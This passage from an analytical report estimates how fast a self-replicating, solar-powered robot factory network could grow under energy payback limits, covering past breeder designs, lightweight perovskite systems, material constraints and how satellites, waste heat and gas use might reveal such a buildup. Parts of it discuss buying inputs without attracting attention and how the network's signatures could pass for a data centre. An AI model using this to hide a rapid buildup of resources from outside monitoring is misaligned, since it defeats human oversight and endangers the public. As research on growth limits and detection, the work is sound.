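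Ferroni and Hopkirk's wider boundary makes more sense for a factory network than it did for Switzerland, because the network has to power its own workforce and store its own electricity. The 100 MW example already counts the storage. If making and installing 1 kWp took 20 hours of robot work, at 1.37 kW for each robot and its computers, the labour would use 27 kWh, less than 2% of the panels' embodied energy. Even with batteries and unused solar power included, a system that repaid its energy in 2.1 years and lasted 15 would return about seven times the energy used to make it.

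## How does energy payback limit the speed of growth?

A network that makes solar panels with its own solar power cannot grow faster than the panels generate the energy used to make them. With an energy payback time of one year, its power supply takes at least eight months to double, even if it uses energy for nothing else. The off-grid system that covers 99% of hours has a payback time of about two years, so a network powered by it needs at least a year and a half. A network that buys its panels can grow faster for as long as its suppliers can keep up.

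Suppose the network's panels generate 100 units of energy a year, and the payback time is T years. Building enough panels to generate one more unit a year then takes T units. If the network puts a share f of its energy into building panels and batteries, it spends 100f units a year and gains 100f/T units of yearly output. Divided by the 100 it already has, that gives

growth rate ≤ f / T

The reinvested share f is the share of energy left after the network has run its machine tools, robots and computers for all other purposes. The energy a robot uses to bolt panels to their mounts counts as reinvested, because it is part of the energy needed to make the panels. At T = 1 year, the doubling time is 0.69 years if the network reinvests everything, 1.4 years if it reinvests half, and 3.5 years if it reinvests a fifth.

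Here are the same three cases for the off-grid systems in the last section:

| Power system for a steady 100 MW | Payback (years) | Doubling time, all energy reinvested (years) | Half reinvested (years) | A fifth reinvested (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in daylight only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S&P Global, no allowance for dark spells | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Vernon, Tucson, with diesel for about 1% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
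| Newkirk and colleagues, 99% of hours | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Vernon, Tucson, every hour on solar | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 10 |

To double every year, a network must reinvest a share of its energy equal to 0.69 times its payback time in years, which is impossible if payback takes longer than 1.44 years. The 99% design takes longer than that, so it could not double annually even if all its energy went to expansion. Using half of the midday surplus would cut payback to about 1.3 years and make annual doubling possible, but expansion would take 90% of the energy. To double every year, a closed network therefore has to accept outages, stop at night, or keep burning some fuel.

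The formula also leaves out the energy needed to replace worn-out equipment. This hardly matters for a fast-growing network, because nearly all its equipment is new, but it matters more for a slow-growing one. With a payback of 2.1 years and a fifth of the network's energy reinvested, replacing each system after 15 years would lengthen the doubling time from about 7 years to about 14.

### The wait before a panel starts work

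Smelters and furnaces use their energy weeks or months before the finished panel generates anything. Call the average wait L. The network pays for the panels it switches on today with energy it generated L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of exp(gL), where g is the growth rate. So the limit becomes

g × exp(gL) = f / T

g has no simple formula, but trial and error finds it quickly. With T = 1 year, f = 1 and L = 0.25 years, g is about 0.82 per year, and the doubling time rises from 0.69 to about 0.85 years.

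A six-month build implies an average wait of roughly three months. Builders commit materials gradually, so the first steel waits six months and the last panel hardly at all. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the same point about factories. If the average wait were a year, the doubling time would be 1.2 years with a one-year payback and 2.0 years with a 2.1-year payback. Newkirk and colleagues were quoted 16 to 24 months for solar projects, but the average wait could be shorter because much of that time goes to design, permits and queues, when no materials are being made.

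A delay lengthens the doubling time by a larger proportion when payback is short. At a payback of 2.1 years, a three-month delay lengthens the doubling time by only 11%. If a future panel repaid its energy in five weeks, the same delay would lengthen the doubling time from 25 days to 66. Cutting embodied energy therefore matters more than building faster for today's panels, but the reverse could be true for much lighter ones.

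### The limit for a whole economy

A power supply also needs factories to make its panels, and those factories need steel, machinery and buildings. Binder's model includes them. It starts from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 industries and record how much each one buys from every other to make a dollar of output. Binder adds official figures on each industry's buildings and machines and how fast they wear out, then replaces the workers with robots and computers. The model gives the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together if all output goes into new buildings and machines, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate.

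Each industry in the model also has its own payback time, which is how long its buildings and machines take to produce as much of its product as is needed, directly or indirectly, to replace them. For electricity, this includes the power used by the panel factory and by the mine, steelworks and trucks that supply it. The result is an energy payback time calculated from business accounts instead of physical measurements.

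One industry's payback can limit the whole economy because, in steady growth, every industry expands at the same rate. Suppose that adding one unit to the yearly electricity supply takes 1.6 units of electricity. Growing the supply at a rate of 0.64 a year would then use all the electricity produced. Machine shops might be able to copy themselves in a month, but they couldn't keep doing so for long without more power.

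Binder compares an economy that runs on today's mix of fuels with one that replaces fuel with electricity and generates that electricity with large solar farms:

| | Today's fuels | Solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Payback, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback, electricity | 30 days | 572 days (1.6 years) |
| Payback, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
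| Payback, computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fastest growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Shortest doubling time | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |

In Binder's solar economy, electricity is by far the slowest industry to copy. Its payback time of 1.57 years would alone hold the doubling time to at least 1.1 years, and the other industries' needs raise it to 1.4 years. About three-quarters of the electricity goes into expanding the electricity supply (a growth rate of 0.48 per year × 1.57 years), which leaves a quarter to build everything else.

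No single industry limits the growth of the fuel-burning economy. It takes seven months to double because a new factory needs construction, machinery, metal and vehicles all at once, and each of those industries needs the others. Binder calculates that free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

These rates are upper limits based on generous assumptions. Plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. The economy builds no offices or anything else needed only for human workers, and nobody consumes anything. Construction delays cut the fuel-burning economy's growth rate from 1.15 to 0.88 even if every project matches the fastest building times demonstrated. However, the model fixes production methods at those used in the US in 2017, when solar power cost more than it does now, which lowers the estimates.

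An off-grid network would probably grow more slowly than 0.48 a year, because it has to store enough power for the night. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.45 a year for solar with four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.79 for today's fuels. If the easy wells ran dry and oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, the fuel-burning economy would still grow at 0.58, so giving up fossil fuels would slow growth more than badly depleted wells would.

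The payback of 1.6 years is also close to the 1.56 years in the last section, which came from converting Fraunhofer ISE's one-year figure to delivered electricity. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the working estimate for an average US site was only 1.0 years, with a range of 0.7 to 1.3. Estimates based on business accounts include transport, repairs and services that a list of furnaces leaves out, and some of those would shrink if robots did the work. For a bare solar farm, a payback of 1 to 1.5 years seems defensible.

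### The solar breeder

In 1977, Joseph Lindmayer's team at Solarex, a panel maker in Maryland, studied the idea of a solar panel factory that runs on its own panels. They called it the solar breeder, and did the work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A typical panel then took 6.4 years to generate as much energy as was used to make it, or 3.8 years under more favourable conditions (Lindmayer, 1977, *Solar breeder*). At 6.4 years, a breeder that used all its energy to make more panels would have taken about 4.4 years to double its capacity.

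*Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays* (Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues, 1977), the team's final report, attributes half of the 6.4-year energy payback time to purifying silicon. Panels for spacecraft had taken an estimated 40 years to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and the industry's goal for panels on the ground was about one year.

Lindmayer and colleagues wrote a computer model of a breeder with up to nine production steps, a battery and day-by-day weather. Half-finished goods were stored between steps, so on a dark day the last steps could stop while an arc furnace in the middle of a five-day run kept going. The model also tracked the breeder's energy debt, which starts with the energy used to make its first array and grows whenever it buys materials or equipment. The panels it sells offset this debt as they generate electricity for their new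 owners.

If the breeder made everything itself and sold all its panels, it would clear its energy debt after about 1.4 payback times. This takes longer than one payback time because the panels start working gradually instead of all on the first day. Buying materials and equipment lengthens the wait, and when they account for two-thirds of the energy, the report's formula gives about 1.7 payback times, which the text rounds up to two.

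Growth made the energy debt harder to clear. The team simulated several growth rules for a breeder using technology they expected soon. When the breeder added a fixed 500 kW of panels to its own roof each year, the array levelled off at about ten times its original size, because new panels eventually only replaced old ones. When it kept 20% of its output, the debt rose almost as steeply as the energy it returned. At 30%, the debt exceeded the energy returned throughout the 30 simulated years.

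Energy researchers call it energy cannibalism when an energy industry grows so fast that building new plants takes at least as much energy as the existing ones supply. This happens when the growth rate times the energy payback time exceeds one, the same limit given at the start of this section.

A breeder and its suppliers can use more energy than its panels generate without the breeder's owners noticing. Suppose panels take two years to generate as much energy as it took to make them, but the factory itself supplies only half a year's worth, and its suppliers use the rest to make the glass, metal and machines it buys. If the factory keeps 30% of its panels, its own solar capacity grows at 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6 a year. Eventually the total number of panels it has made, kept or sold, grows at that rate too. Making them then takes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the electricity they generate. The factory would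 look self-sufficient on its own meter because its suppliers' power stations would cover the difference.

The same test applies to the whole solar industry. At the 1977 payback time of 6.4 years, an industry growing faster than about 17% a year would have used more energy than its panels produced. At today's world-average payback time of about 1.1 years, an industry growing 27% a year uses roughly a quarter of its panels' output to make more panels, and would have to grow almost 150% a year to use all of it.

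Cannibalism would give a country that builds solar farms to replace coal a reason to slow down, because fast growth would delay the savings. A factory network might accept it for years, because future capacity matters more to it than current power. But its robots cannot run on electricity that has already gone into making panels. With S&P Global's design, which repays its energy in 1.1 years, a network that doubled annually would have 24% of its power left for everything else.

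### The factory in Frederick

Solarex built a factory in Frederick, Maryland, with its own panels on a long, south-sloping roof. Clean Energy Authority's *BP Solar to close iconic solar-powered building, refocus solar efforts* dates the factory to 1981 and describes the roof as the largest photovoltaic array in the world at the time. Site Selection's *Maryland Spotlight* dates the factory to 1982. By then Solarex was the largest maker of panels for use on Earth, with more than 600 employees and factories on four continents, according to COMARA's *Peter Varadi Obit* (2022), an obituary of its co-founder.

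The array could deliver 200 kW in full sun, according to Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring*. None of these accounts gives the share of the factory's load that it met, so the following is a rough estimate. If each kilowatt of panels generated 1,300 kWh a year in Maryland, the roof supplied 260 MWh a year, an average of 30 kW. If the building's 120,000 square feet (about 11,000 square metres) of floor used 300 kWh per square metre a year, a modest figure for a factory, the roof met about 8% of the load. A plant that also grew silicon crystals would have used more, so the share could easily have been 2 or 3%.

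The roof would have been just as inadequate for making panels. At the energy use that Lindmayer had measured, a year of its output could make about 31 kW of new panels from raw materials. Frederick was therefore a conventional factory that ran mostly on outside power and displayed its product on the roof. It also depended on its owners' wider business. Solarex passed to the oil company Amoco in 1983 and later to BP, which moved production to countries such as India and China. When BP announced in 2011 that it would close the building, 80 people worked there, down from as many as 500.

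### Borrowing energy from outside

A network that wants to grow quickly would benefit from depending on others, as Frederick did. When it buys a panel, somebody else has already spent the energy to make it. The off-grid system that covers 99% of hours for a 100 MW load takes about 1,860 GWh to make, roughly twice what the network uses in a year. A closed network would have to set aside that much of its own energy before it could double.

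The same formula applies in dollars. At S&P Global's prices, the panels and batteries cost about $1.4 billion. The 69,000 robots in the 100 MW example do about $2.8 billion of work a year, enough to pay for the power system in six months. But the network also has to pay for the next 69,000 robots. At $100,000 each, robots and power together cost $8.3 billion, or three years' earnings, so the doubling time is at least 2.1 years. If robots cost $30,000, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes, the minimum drops to about 11 months. For an open network, the price of robots therefore matters more than the price of panels.

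Gas has a similar effect. Binder's payback times for oil and gas extraction and for fuel-burning power stations are both around a month, so if energy payback were the only limit, a gas-fired network could double in weeks. In practice, the supply of engines, wells and pipelines would limit its growth. Gas can also supply the energy to make the network's first solar panels, as could a grid connection, which would draw on power stations that other people have already built.

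The supply of panels from outside the network also limits its growth. A 100 MW network that doubled every year would buy about 0.9 GWp of panels in its first year, 57 GWp in its seventh and 114 GWp in its eighth. US factories can assemble nearly 70 GW of panels a year, as Canary Media (2026) reported in June, so the eighth year's order would exceed the country's capacity. The US makes far fewer of the cells inside the panels. Suniva, one of the few American cell makers, can produce 1 GW a year in Georgia, and the first year's order would take almost all of it. If the network also bought abroad, its order would reach the world's 600 GWp a year in the eleventh year.

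No buyer could get near that without sending prices up and attracting attention. Suppose the most the network can buy is 5% of world output, or 30 GWp a year, with batteries to match. It can then double annually for six years, by which time it has 57 GWp of panels and a 6.4 GW load. After that it has to make the rest itself, and its growth rate becomes

growth rate = f / T + panels bought each year ÷ panels already installed

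The second term shrinks as the network gets bigger. If half of its energy goes into making its own systems, with a payback time of 2.1 years, the switch looks like this:

| Panels installed (GWp) | Load (GW) | Time to the next doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 114 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 228 | 26 | 2.1 |
| 456 | 51 | 2.4 |
| 912 | 102 | 2.6 |
| Much larger | | 2.9 |

As the network gradually turns from open to closed, the energy limit slows its growth more and more. The network reaches 102 GW after about 13 years, instead of the ten that annual doubling would take. The delay is fairly mild because the network has already grown 64-fold on energy from outside before the limit begins to matter.

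Losing its suppliers early would delay the network's growth much more. If an export ban cut the network off completely after three years, when its load was only 0.8 GW, the network would need seven more doublings of 2.9 years each to reach 102 GW. That would take about 20 more years, or about ten if it put all its energy into making panels and batteries.

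## Could panels be redesigned to repay their energy in weeks?

In theory, they could. Damon Binder has designed a solar power system, made mostly of plastic film, iron ore, steel and aluminium, that would repay its energy in four to ten days. Nobody has built it, and some of its parts have worked only in laboratories. It would also speed up the growth of a closed network less than those figures suggest. In Binder's model of a whole economy, the doubling time would still be about five and a half months even if energy were free, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

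One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note thought it was too optimistic about doubling times. This reader argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels repay their energy, which takes one to four years, and that storage for smelters and chip fabs would slow it further. Another replied that no physical law requires payback to take a year rather than a day or two, and pointed to duckweed, a tiny floating plant that can double in days. The first reader mostly accepted this, but expected payback times to stop falling once panels became too flimsy to survive a windstorm.

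Duckweed shows that something powered only by sunlight can copy itself in days, but it is weak evidence about power supplies. Binder notes that even algae, which can double in hours, can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. The windstorm objection is stronger because it concerns how much material a panel needs.

### Earlier designs

NASA sponsored a 1980 summer study of a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-ton "seed" that would spend a year unpacking itself and then make 100 tons of its own components every year. Robots would dig up lunar soil for a chemical plant, and a roof of solar cells over the whole site would supply between 0.47 and 11.5 MW, nominally 1.7 MW. At 1.7 MW, each kilogram of new factory would take about 540 MJ, five times as much as the robot materials took in the earlier example.

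The team chose the one-year replication time as a trial value, rather than deriving it from this energy budget, and then checked whether the rest of the design looked feasible. The power supply was doubtful. With 15% efficient cells, a flat roof over the 120-metre-wide site would produce about 2.3 MW with the sun overhead but only 0.7 MW averaged over the lunar month. Freitas and Zachary cite earlier work on space manufacturing, which found that 4–10% of a system would still have to come from Earth, including microelectronics and ball bearings.

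In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a similar system for deserts on Earth. Small robots called auxons would scrape up dirt, extract metals and silicon from it in electric furnaces, and make more robots and solar panels. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the auxons as 10 to 30 cm long, running on electrified ceramic tracks, with about one for every 10 square metres. Their population would double every three to six months. The book's comparison of self-copying machines lists them at about 20 kg each, with a replication time of roughly 140 days.

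Lackner and Wendt treated energy as abundant. According to Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they reasoned that 300 to 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre by day, so the robots could use ordinary dirt with 5% iron instead of ore with 30%. The furnaces would run at up to 2,300°C. But a growing network is always short of energy. The design partly allows for this by using only common elements, so the furnaces don't have to heat far more dirt than the colony needs.

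By a rough estimate, the proposal allowed little energy for construction. If the panels were 15% efficient and the desert averaged 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, doubling in 140 days would leave about 145 kWh to build everything on each square metre, including the track, furnaces and robots. Making today's panels, with their mounts and inverters, takes about 350 kWh per square metre alone. Lackner and Wendt were trying to show that the idea wasn't impossible, and they estimated that developing it would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion.

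In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals. Larger things generally take longer to copy themselves, and the book suggests that machines a metre across or larger would need months or years. The artificial systems are weak evidence for this, since the lunar factory's replication time was a guess. The book also describes a 1998 proposal by Ignatiev and colleagues for a rover that would make solar cells from lunar soil. Growing 25 watts of cells would take about 300 watt-hours of electricity, which the cells would generate in about 12 hours. This excludes the energy needed to make the rover.

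### A power system built to last a year

Binder counts the energy needed to make the whole power system, including the batteries and cables. His main idea is to stop building panels to last. A normal panel is heavy because glass, an aluminium frame and steel mounts have to protect it for 25 years. If the power supply doubles every few weeks or months, nearly all of it is new, so a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

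His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. In this arrangement, called a tandem cell, the upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the near-infrared that passes through it. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep water out. With its staples, the film weighs 100 grams per square metre, compared with about 12 kg for a modern silicon panel without its mounts.

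Making a square metre of this film takes 4.1 MJ, or just over 1 kWh. Nearly half of that goes into the plastic, 29% into the water barrier and 7% into the perovskite. Binder assumes the panel is 25% efficient and loses a fifth of its output to dust, heat and wiring, so it averages 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place. At that rate, it would generate as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

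The rest of the system takes more energy than the panels:

- Copper cables carry the current at 1,500 volts to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for transmission. Binder uses ordinary silicon switches in the converters because silicon carbide, which would allow a lighter design, grows too slowly.
- Aluminium lines carry the power to distant factories at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. A kilowatt sent 1,000 km needs about 16 kg of line, most of it steel towers.
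- Iron-air batteries turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy they take in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, so the site needs more panels.

Batteries usually take many times more energy to make than they can store. The strength of their chemical bonds limits how much they store, and making materials with strong bonds takes a similar amount of energy or more. Binder's batteries store energy in iron ore because it takes almost no energy to dig up. They take 3.8 MJ to make for each megajoule of storage, compared with the roughly 250 MJ assumed for lithium batteries in the earlier calculations.

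| Energy payback, with batteries (days) | Factories beside the panels | Factories 1,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and lines | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 4.3 | 10.4 |
| Whole system at the thermodynamic floor | 1.2 | 3.4 |

An off-grid network would place its factories beside the panels, so the first column applies until the panels cover too much land. Supplying a steady 100 MW would take about 3.4 square kilometres of film weighing about 340 tonnes. The panels in S&P Global's design for the same load would weigh about 23,000 tonnes.

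Neither design accounts for cloudy spells, and Binder's batteries hold only about 12 hours of power. Roughly doubling the panels and adding 50% more batteries, the difference between S&P Global's design and Newkirk and colleagues' 99% design, would raise the payback time from 4.3 to about 7.6 days.

### The floor on energy per kilogram

Almost all of the improvement comes from using less material, because there is much less room to cut the energy needed per kilogram. The Gibbs free energy of the reaction sets the least energy that can turn ore into metal. For steel this minimum is about 6.6 MJ per kilogram, and today's processes take about 13 MJ. For aluminium it is 29 MJ per kilogram, compared with 76 MJ today.

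Industry has spent decades reducing this gap, and the best iron and aluminium plants are already within about a factor of two of the floor. Getting closer usually takes more heat-recovery equipment, which also takes energy to make. Copper's floor is below zero because burning the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than separating the metal requires. In practice, most of the energy used to produce copper goes into crushing rock, which this floor doesn't include.

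If every material in Binder's system reached its minimum energy use per kilogram, the payback time would fall by a factor of three or four. Cutting it from about a year to ten days takes a factor of nearly 40, which no improvement in smelting could provide. The lighter design achieves that reduction at today's energy use per kilogram.

### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the power supply double every 7.2 days if the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries took no energy to build. Doubling would take longer because building them takes energy, and a fast-growing network has little time to spread that energy over their output.

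Binder describes each factory by its break-even time, which is how long it must run before the energy in the goods it makes equals the energy used to build it. For example, an aluminium smelting pot that lasts a year takes 2.6 million MJ to build, more than half of it for the carbon blocks. The pot makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which takes about 62 million MJ, so it breaks even after 16 days. If the pot ran for decades, the energy used to build it would hardly matter. But if the network grows by 10% a day, the average pot is only ten days old, and building it took more energy than making all its metal so far.

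For each step of production, Binder multiplies the days of payback that it adds by its break-even time. He then adds up the 36 steps. T0 is the payback time without factories, T1 is the total of the products, and g is the growth rate per day. The energy budget balances when

T0 × g + T1 × g² = 1

The first term is the energy that goes into panels, cables and batteries, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories that make them. For factories 1,000 km from the panels, T0 is 10.4 days and T1 is 154 days squared, so

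10.4g + 154g² = 1, which gives g = 0.054 per day

The power supply then doubles in about 13 days (0.69 / 0.054). At that rate, the network would use 56% of its energy to make panels, cables and batteries, and 44% for factories.

Smelting aluminium contributes 30% of T1. Making transmission towers contributes 19%, and making the silicon switches for the converters contributes 11%. Refining copper and making the battery catalyst contribute about 5% each. The shares for aluminium and towers are large because of the long power lines, so moving the factories next to the panels cuts T1 from 154 to 66.

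| Design | Payback without factories (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With construction delays too (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, daylight only | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with batteries | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km away, daylight only | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Batteries slow growth very little on site because they keep the factories working all night. Without them, the network would have to build more factories to make the same amount in daylight alone.

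The delays in the last column are short because Binder assumes that robots build most factories in two to three weeks. The hottest, such as the smelting pots, take up to five because the lining cracks if it heats too quickly. Real projects have taken much longer. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months, and the solar and battery system in Sparks took nearly four. But building time affects the energy limit less than one might expect. If every factory took eight months, the equation for the 1,000 km design would still allow the power supply to double in about 39 days. The network would have to start each factory when the network was about 70 times smaller than it would be when the factory was finished. There would be enough energy to do this, but it would require a lot of confidence in the design.

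Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated the materials and building time of each factory, and another version helped design the power system. Binder checked the break-even times of the ten largest contributors against US industry data. Two of the designs are heavier than today's equivalents, and the rest are one to six times lighter, except for the truck fleet, which is 19 times lighter because it would run around the clock. With today's factories in place of the AI's designs, the doubling time is 32 days. Errors in the factory designs could therefore double or triple the doubling time, but are unlikely to raise it to a year.

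### Would the panels survive outdoors?

Wind would be the greatest danger to the film. A gale of 30 metres per second exerts a pressure of about 540 newtons on each square metre. If a fifth of that acted as suction, it would pull the film upwards with a force more than a hundred times the film's weight. Binder allows 11 grams of steel staples per square metre, which seems far too little in loose sand. But using ten times as much steel would lengthen the energy payback time on site only from 4.3 to about 4.8 days.

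Perovskites are harder to protect because moisture, oxygen, heat and ultraviolet light all damage them. In tandem cells with two perovskite layers, the lower layer usually contains tin, which reacts with oxygen especially easily. The best of these cells have reached an efficiency of 28%, but only at small laboratory sizes. Oxford PV, a British company, shipped the first commercial panels containing perovskite in 2024. These panels are good evidence that factories can make perovskite panels. However, Oxford PV puts the perovskite on top of an ordinary silicon cell and seals it behind glass, so the panels provide little evidence that a thin plastic film would protect it.

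Researchers typically test tandems with two perovskite layers for hundreds of hours under steady light. A year in Binder's sunny location delivers as much light as 1,750 hours of full sun, along with rain, dust and hundreds of cold nights. Passing a 1,750-hour laboratory test would therefore show that a cell could handle a year of light, but not that it could handle the weather.

However, a fast-growing network could manage with panels that last much less than a year. If its power supply doubles every 13 days, it is about 120 times larger after 90 days, so replacing the panels that are 90 days old means replacing less than 1% of the total. Even if every part of the power system had to be replaced after 30 days, the doubling time would lengthen only from 13 days to about 16. A 30-day life would be a greater burden once growth stopped, because replacing everything monthly would take about a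 third of the network's power, compared with 3% if the system lasted a year.

The greater danger is an unknown flaw. With a doubling time of 16 days, only about 7% of the panels are more than 60 days old. If a defect made panels fail at that age, nobody would find out until the other 93% had been installed with the same defect. A careful builder would therefore test each design outdoors for at least as long as it had to last, which could take longer than several doublings. AI could speed up the search for better materials but not the outdoor tests, and heating samples to age them faster doesn't always reproduce outdoor aging.

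The batteries have a similar but less serious problem. Their catalyst, made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, has worked for only hundreds of hours so far. If it failed, using a simpler one would cut the share of energy the batteries return from 55% to 50%. Existing iron-air batteries are designed to discharge over about 100 hours, so Binder's would have to deliver power roughly eight times as fast from the same amount of stored energy to discharge in one night.

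### Materials, mines and robots

Binder finds that reserves of most elements are sufficient for a very large system. Supplying 18 TW, roughly the world's present energy use, would take 16 million tonnes of copper out of reserves of 980 million. Demand for iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would exceed known reserves before the system reached 100 TW. Seawater contains far more iodine, and other perovskites may not need caesium. The carbon in the plastic comes from oil, gas or coal, but 100 MW needs only about 370 tonnes.

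Yearly iodine production would limit a fast-growing network long before reserves ran low. By Binder's figures, 100 MW of the system contains about 9 tonnes of iodine. If the world produces about 33,000 tonnes a year, a network that started at 100 MW and doubled every 16 days would contain a full year's output after about six months, at roughly 370 GW. To keep growing that fast, it would have to develop new sources or change the recipe.

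Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note objected that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. The reply was that some of this delay is bureaucratic, that robots could work day and night, and that a network could open mines in larger batches, such as eight times as many every three years. That would work for a network that doubled every year. But if the network doubled every 16 days, construction alone would last 59 doublings, so the network would need mines that opened in weeks or would have to rely on existing ones.

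The robots are also unproven. Binder assumes that 1 kW robots would need as many hours as human crews to install the system. They would use so little energy that even robots ten times slower would hardly affect the payback time, but the network would need ten times as many. Binder also doubts whether robots, vehicles and chips could be copied as quickly as solar film, because their supply chains are much longer, and he leaves open whether they would hold back the rest of the system.

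### What a small group could use now

Products on sale today could shorten the energy payback time by perhaps a sixth. Laying silicon panels flat on the ground, without mounts or aluminium frames, would save about 350 of the estimated 1,500 kWh that 1 kWp of panels takes to make and install. Flat panels generate less than tilted ones, but if the loss were 10%, payback at an average US site would still fall from about 12 months to 10. The panels would also be more exposed to floods and dust, which a network could accept if it planned to replace them early.

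Iron-air batteries are the other part of Binder's design that is already on sale, and Crusoe has ordered some. They would not yet replace lithium batteries for nightly use.

A development programme would have to produce a perovskite tandem that survives outdoors in plastic, a water barrier without pinholes over square kilometres, machines that coat the film by the roll, and factories light enough to repay their energy in weeks. Binder's estimate allows for decades of engineering advances. Very capable AI might shorten that considerably, but a group that wanted to start expanding at once would have to use gas or silicon panels, whose energy payback time is one to three years for a whole off-grid system.

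## Would the energy use reveal the buildup?

Outsiders would probably notice a network that drew 100 MW, but they might well take it for a data centre or a solar farm. Satellites, heat sensors and public records are good at detecting that a large site exists but much weaker at identifying its purpose.

### What shows at each size

The table uses the earlier designs, which have either 890 MWp of panels for each 100 MW of load or gas engines that are 40% efficient. Nearly all the electricity a site uses ends up as heat, and the engines give off another 150 MW of heat for every 100 MW of electricity they generate.

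| Average load | Solar field (km²) | Or gas burned (million cubic feet a day) | Waste heat on solar power (MW) | Waste heat on gas (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1.5 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 100 MW | 15 | 20 | 100 | 250 |
| 1 GW | 150 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 GW | 1,500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

The solar field is visible in satellite images even at 10 MW. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten metres across, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and a field of 1.5 square kilometres fills 15,000 of those pixels. *SolarNet* (2019) describes software that found hundreds of large solar farms in China, including some in deserts, on mountains and on lakes. *GloSoFarID* (2024) extended this mapping to rural areas around the world, using images from 2021 to 2023.

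Small arrays on roofs are much harder to map. Malof, Li and colleagues (2019) needed high-resolution aerial images to map individual arrays across Connecticut in *Mapping solar array location, size, and capacity using deep learning*. General-purpose AI models still make mistakes at this scale. In *Retrieval-Guided Photovoltaic Inventory Estimation from Satellite Imagery for Distribution Grid Planning* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both reported panels on a bare roof in Tacoma, probably because of dark shading. GPT-5.2 also missed an array of five to ten panels in Oxford. GPT-4o got both roofs right once it could compare them with similar ones.

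Those arrays were thousands of times smaller than the 89 MWp field that a 10 MW network would need, so such errors matter little here. Out-of-date maps matter more, because a network that doubled every year would grow eightfold in the three years after GloSoFarID's last images.

The solar field of a 100 MW network, about 890 MWp, would be large and visible but not necessarily suspicious, because the world installs the equivalent of about 670 such fields every year. The field of a 1 GW network would rank among the world's largest solar parks. The field of a 10 GW network would cover about as much land as Greater London, more than any solar park today.

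Gas use becomes conspicuous somewhere between 100 MW and 1 GW. A 10 MW site burns about as much gas as an ordinary factory with large boilers. A 100 MW plant needs good pollution controls to stay under 250 tons of emissions a year, the threshold for a full federal air review. A 1 GW site needs a pipeline half the size of Project Jupiter's.

The best evidence on waste heat comes from data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW. A data centre of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. They cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to fix a threshold, because a classifier that caught half of all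 sites below 10 MW would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

A robot factory's heat is much harder to detect. A 10 MW data centre gives off 5,000 watts of heat per square metre of building, while the machining hall in the 100 MW example gives off 60 watts per square metre (6 MW over 100,000 square metres). The computers that direct the robots draw about 26 MW, and the building that houses them would be the hottest. An observer looking for heat would therefore see something like a medium-sized data centre with a big warehouse next to it.

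### What outsiders learned about xAI's turbines

xAI's turbines in and near Memphis are the best-documented case of outsiders measuring a private gas plant. The first ones arrived in June 2024. By late August the press had reported that xAI was running them without permits, according to the OECD's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2024), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. So outsiders knew about the plant before the computers started up.

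Counting the turbines took much longer. In January 2025 xAI applied for permits for 15 of them. In April, ten months after the first turbines had arrived, a flight commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, found 35. Thermal images showed 33 of them giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The county permitted 15 in July, and an October satellite image examined by the Federation of American Scientists showed 12.

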